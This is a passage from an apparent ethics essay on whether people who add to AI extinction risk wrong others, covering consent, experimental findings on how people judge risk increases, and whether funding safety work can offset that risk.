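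Lack of consent is the most serious of these complaints. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks whether his passengers would like him to jump a gap in a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The suggestion is reckless, but he does ask for their consent. The head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model has asked very few of the eight billion people whose lives are at risk. Similarly, a passenger who knowingly gets into Beth's car has accepted some of the danger, unlike Adam.

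Nobody could get individual consent from everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, as patients do in medicine, large engineering projects would be impossible. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and says this hasn't happened. A town that votes for a nuclear plant gives consent of this kind, though the losing side and people downwind may still object. Democratic consent would weaken the complaint against individual AI workers but not remove it, because no electorate includes everyone who would die.

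Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks these deserve very serious weight, but he doesn't trust calculations with such small probabilities enough to conclude from them alone that taking the risk is always wrong. He thinks the actual risk from AI is far higher, in double-digit percentages.

### How people judge the same increase at different levels of risk

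A given increase in risk adds the same number of expected deaths however high the risk already was. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, tested whether people judge increases in risk this way. They recruited 1,019 people online and gave each of them one of eight stories about a man called Harry.

In four of the stories, Harry can save two people for certain by raising the chance that four bystanders die by 25 percentage points. In the other four, he can lower the chance that eight people die by 25 points, but only by killing one bystander. In expectation, every plan therefore saves two people and causes one death. Participants answered on a scale from −5 (very confident that Harry should not do it) to 5 (very confident that he should).

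| Where the 25-point change happens | Average rating when Harry raises the risk to four bystanders | Average rating when Harry lowers the risk to eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

When Harry's plan raised the bystanders' risk, participants liked it less the higher that risk already was. When he was lowering a risk, the starting level made no significant difference. A later study with 222 people found a partial explanation: participants thought raising the risk from 75% to 100% did more harm to the bystanders than raising it from 0% to 25%.

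In another study, with 329 people, the final level of risk mattered much more than the size of the increase. Plans that ended at a 50% risk got an average rating of 1.27, and those that ended at 100% got −1.18. Whether Harry had added 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference, even among the 235 people who correctly remembered both the starting and the final risk.

The preference held when people compared two plans side by side. In a study of 395 people, participants on average preferred raising four people's risk of death from 0% to 85% over raising another four people's risk from 85% to 100%. The plan they preferred adds 3.4 expected deaths, and the other adds 0.6. They had no significant preference between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2.

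Ryazanov and colleagues asked whether Harry should act, not how much blame he would deserve, and the smallest increase they tested was five percentage points, or 50,000 times the AI contributor's. Still, their results give reason to distrust quick judgments about contributors. An engineer's small addition to the danger may seem monstrous to someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and excusable to someone who thinks the danger is tiny. Part of that difference could come from the level of danger each person has in mind rather than from anything the engineer does.

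### Whether safety work or donations can offset the risk

A contributor who adds to the risk might try to make up for it by funding safety research, as some people pay to offset their carbon emissions. The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity distinguish sequestering, which means taking carbon back out of the atmosphere, from forestalling, which means paying for other people to emit less. Berkey (2024) summarizes their view in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* as holding that sequestering will often make a risky act permissible but forestalling typically won't. Berkey is skeptical of this view and proposes a different account.

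The distinction seems right in Beth's case. Automatic brakes that reliably stopped her car before it hit anyone would remove most of the risk she creates. Suppose instead that she drives drunk in an ordinary car but pays for another drunk driver on the same road to take a taxi. Adam is as safe as if she had stayed home and paid nothing, but most people would still think she should not drive. Likewise, an engineer who repairs the faulty part she designed is in a better moral position than one who leaves it alone and pays for repairs at another reactor.

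The philosopher Orri Stefansson objects that the people whom an emitter harms may not be the people whom the offset helps. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that changing who suffers is different from making anybody's prospects worse. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, they illustrate the difference with a lottery. Shaking the bag before someone draws a ball may change who gets picked, but it doesn't worsen anyone's odds.

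Stefansson's objection has much less force against offsetting a risk of extinction, because the same 8.3 billion people face the added danger and benefit from the reduction. If a contributor adds one microdoom and removes one at the same time, everyone's chance of dying from AI stays the same. If the contributor instead spent about $33 million to save 8,300 people from malaria, at $4,000 a life, everyone else would still face the extra risk. And if saving enough lives could make up for any wrong, a rich enough person could buy permission to murder.

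In practice, it is hard to know how much safety work is enough. Under the two earlier models of safety careers, a contributor would have to fund either a sixteenth of a career or 50 careers to cancel one microdoom. The money must also pay for work that would not otherwise happen, and the work must succeed before the danger arrives. An engineer who can fix a danger in her own system has a much better claim to have offset it than one who donates to a safety organization and hopes the effects are equal. A safety researcher whose own job lowers the risk, even at a lab that Carlsmith would call harmful, has no added risk to offset.
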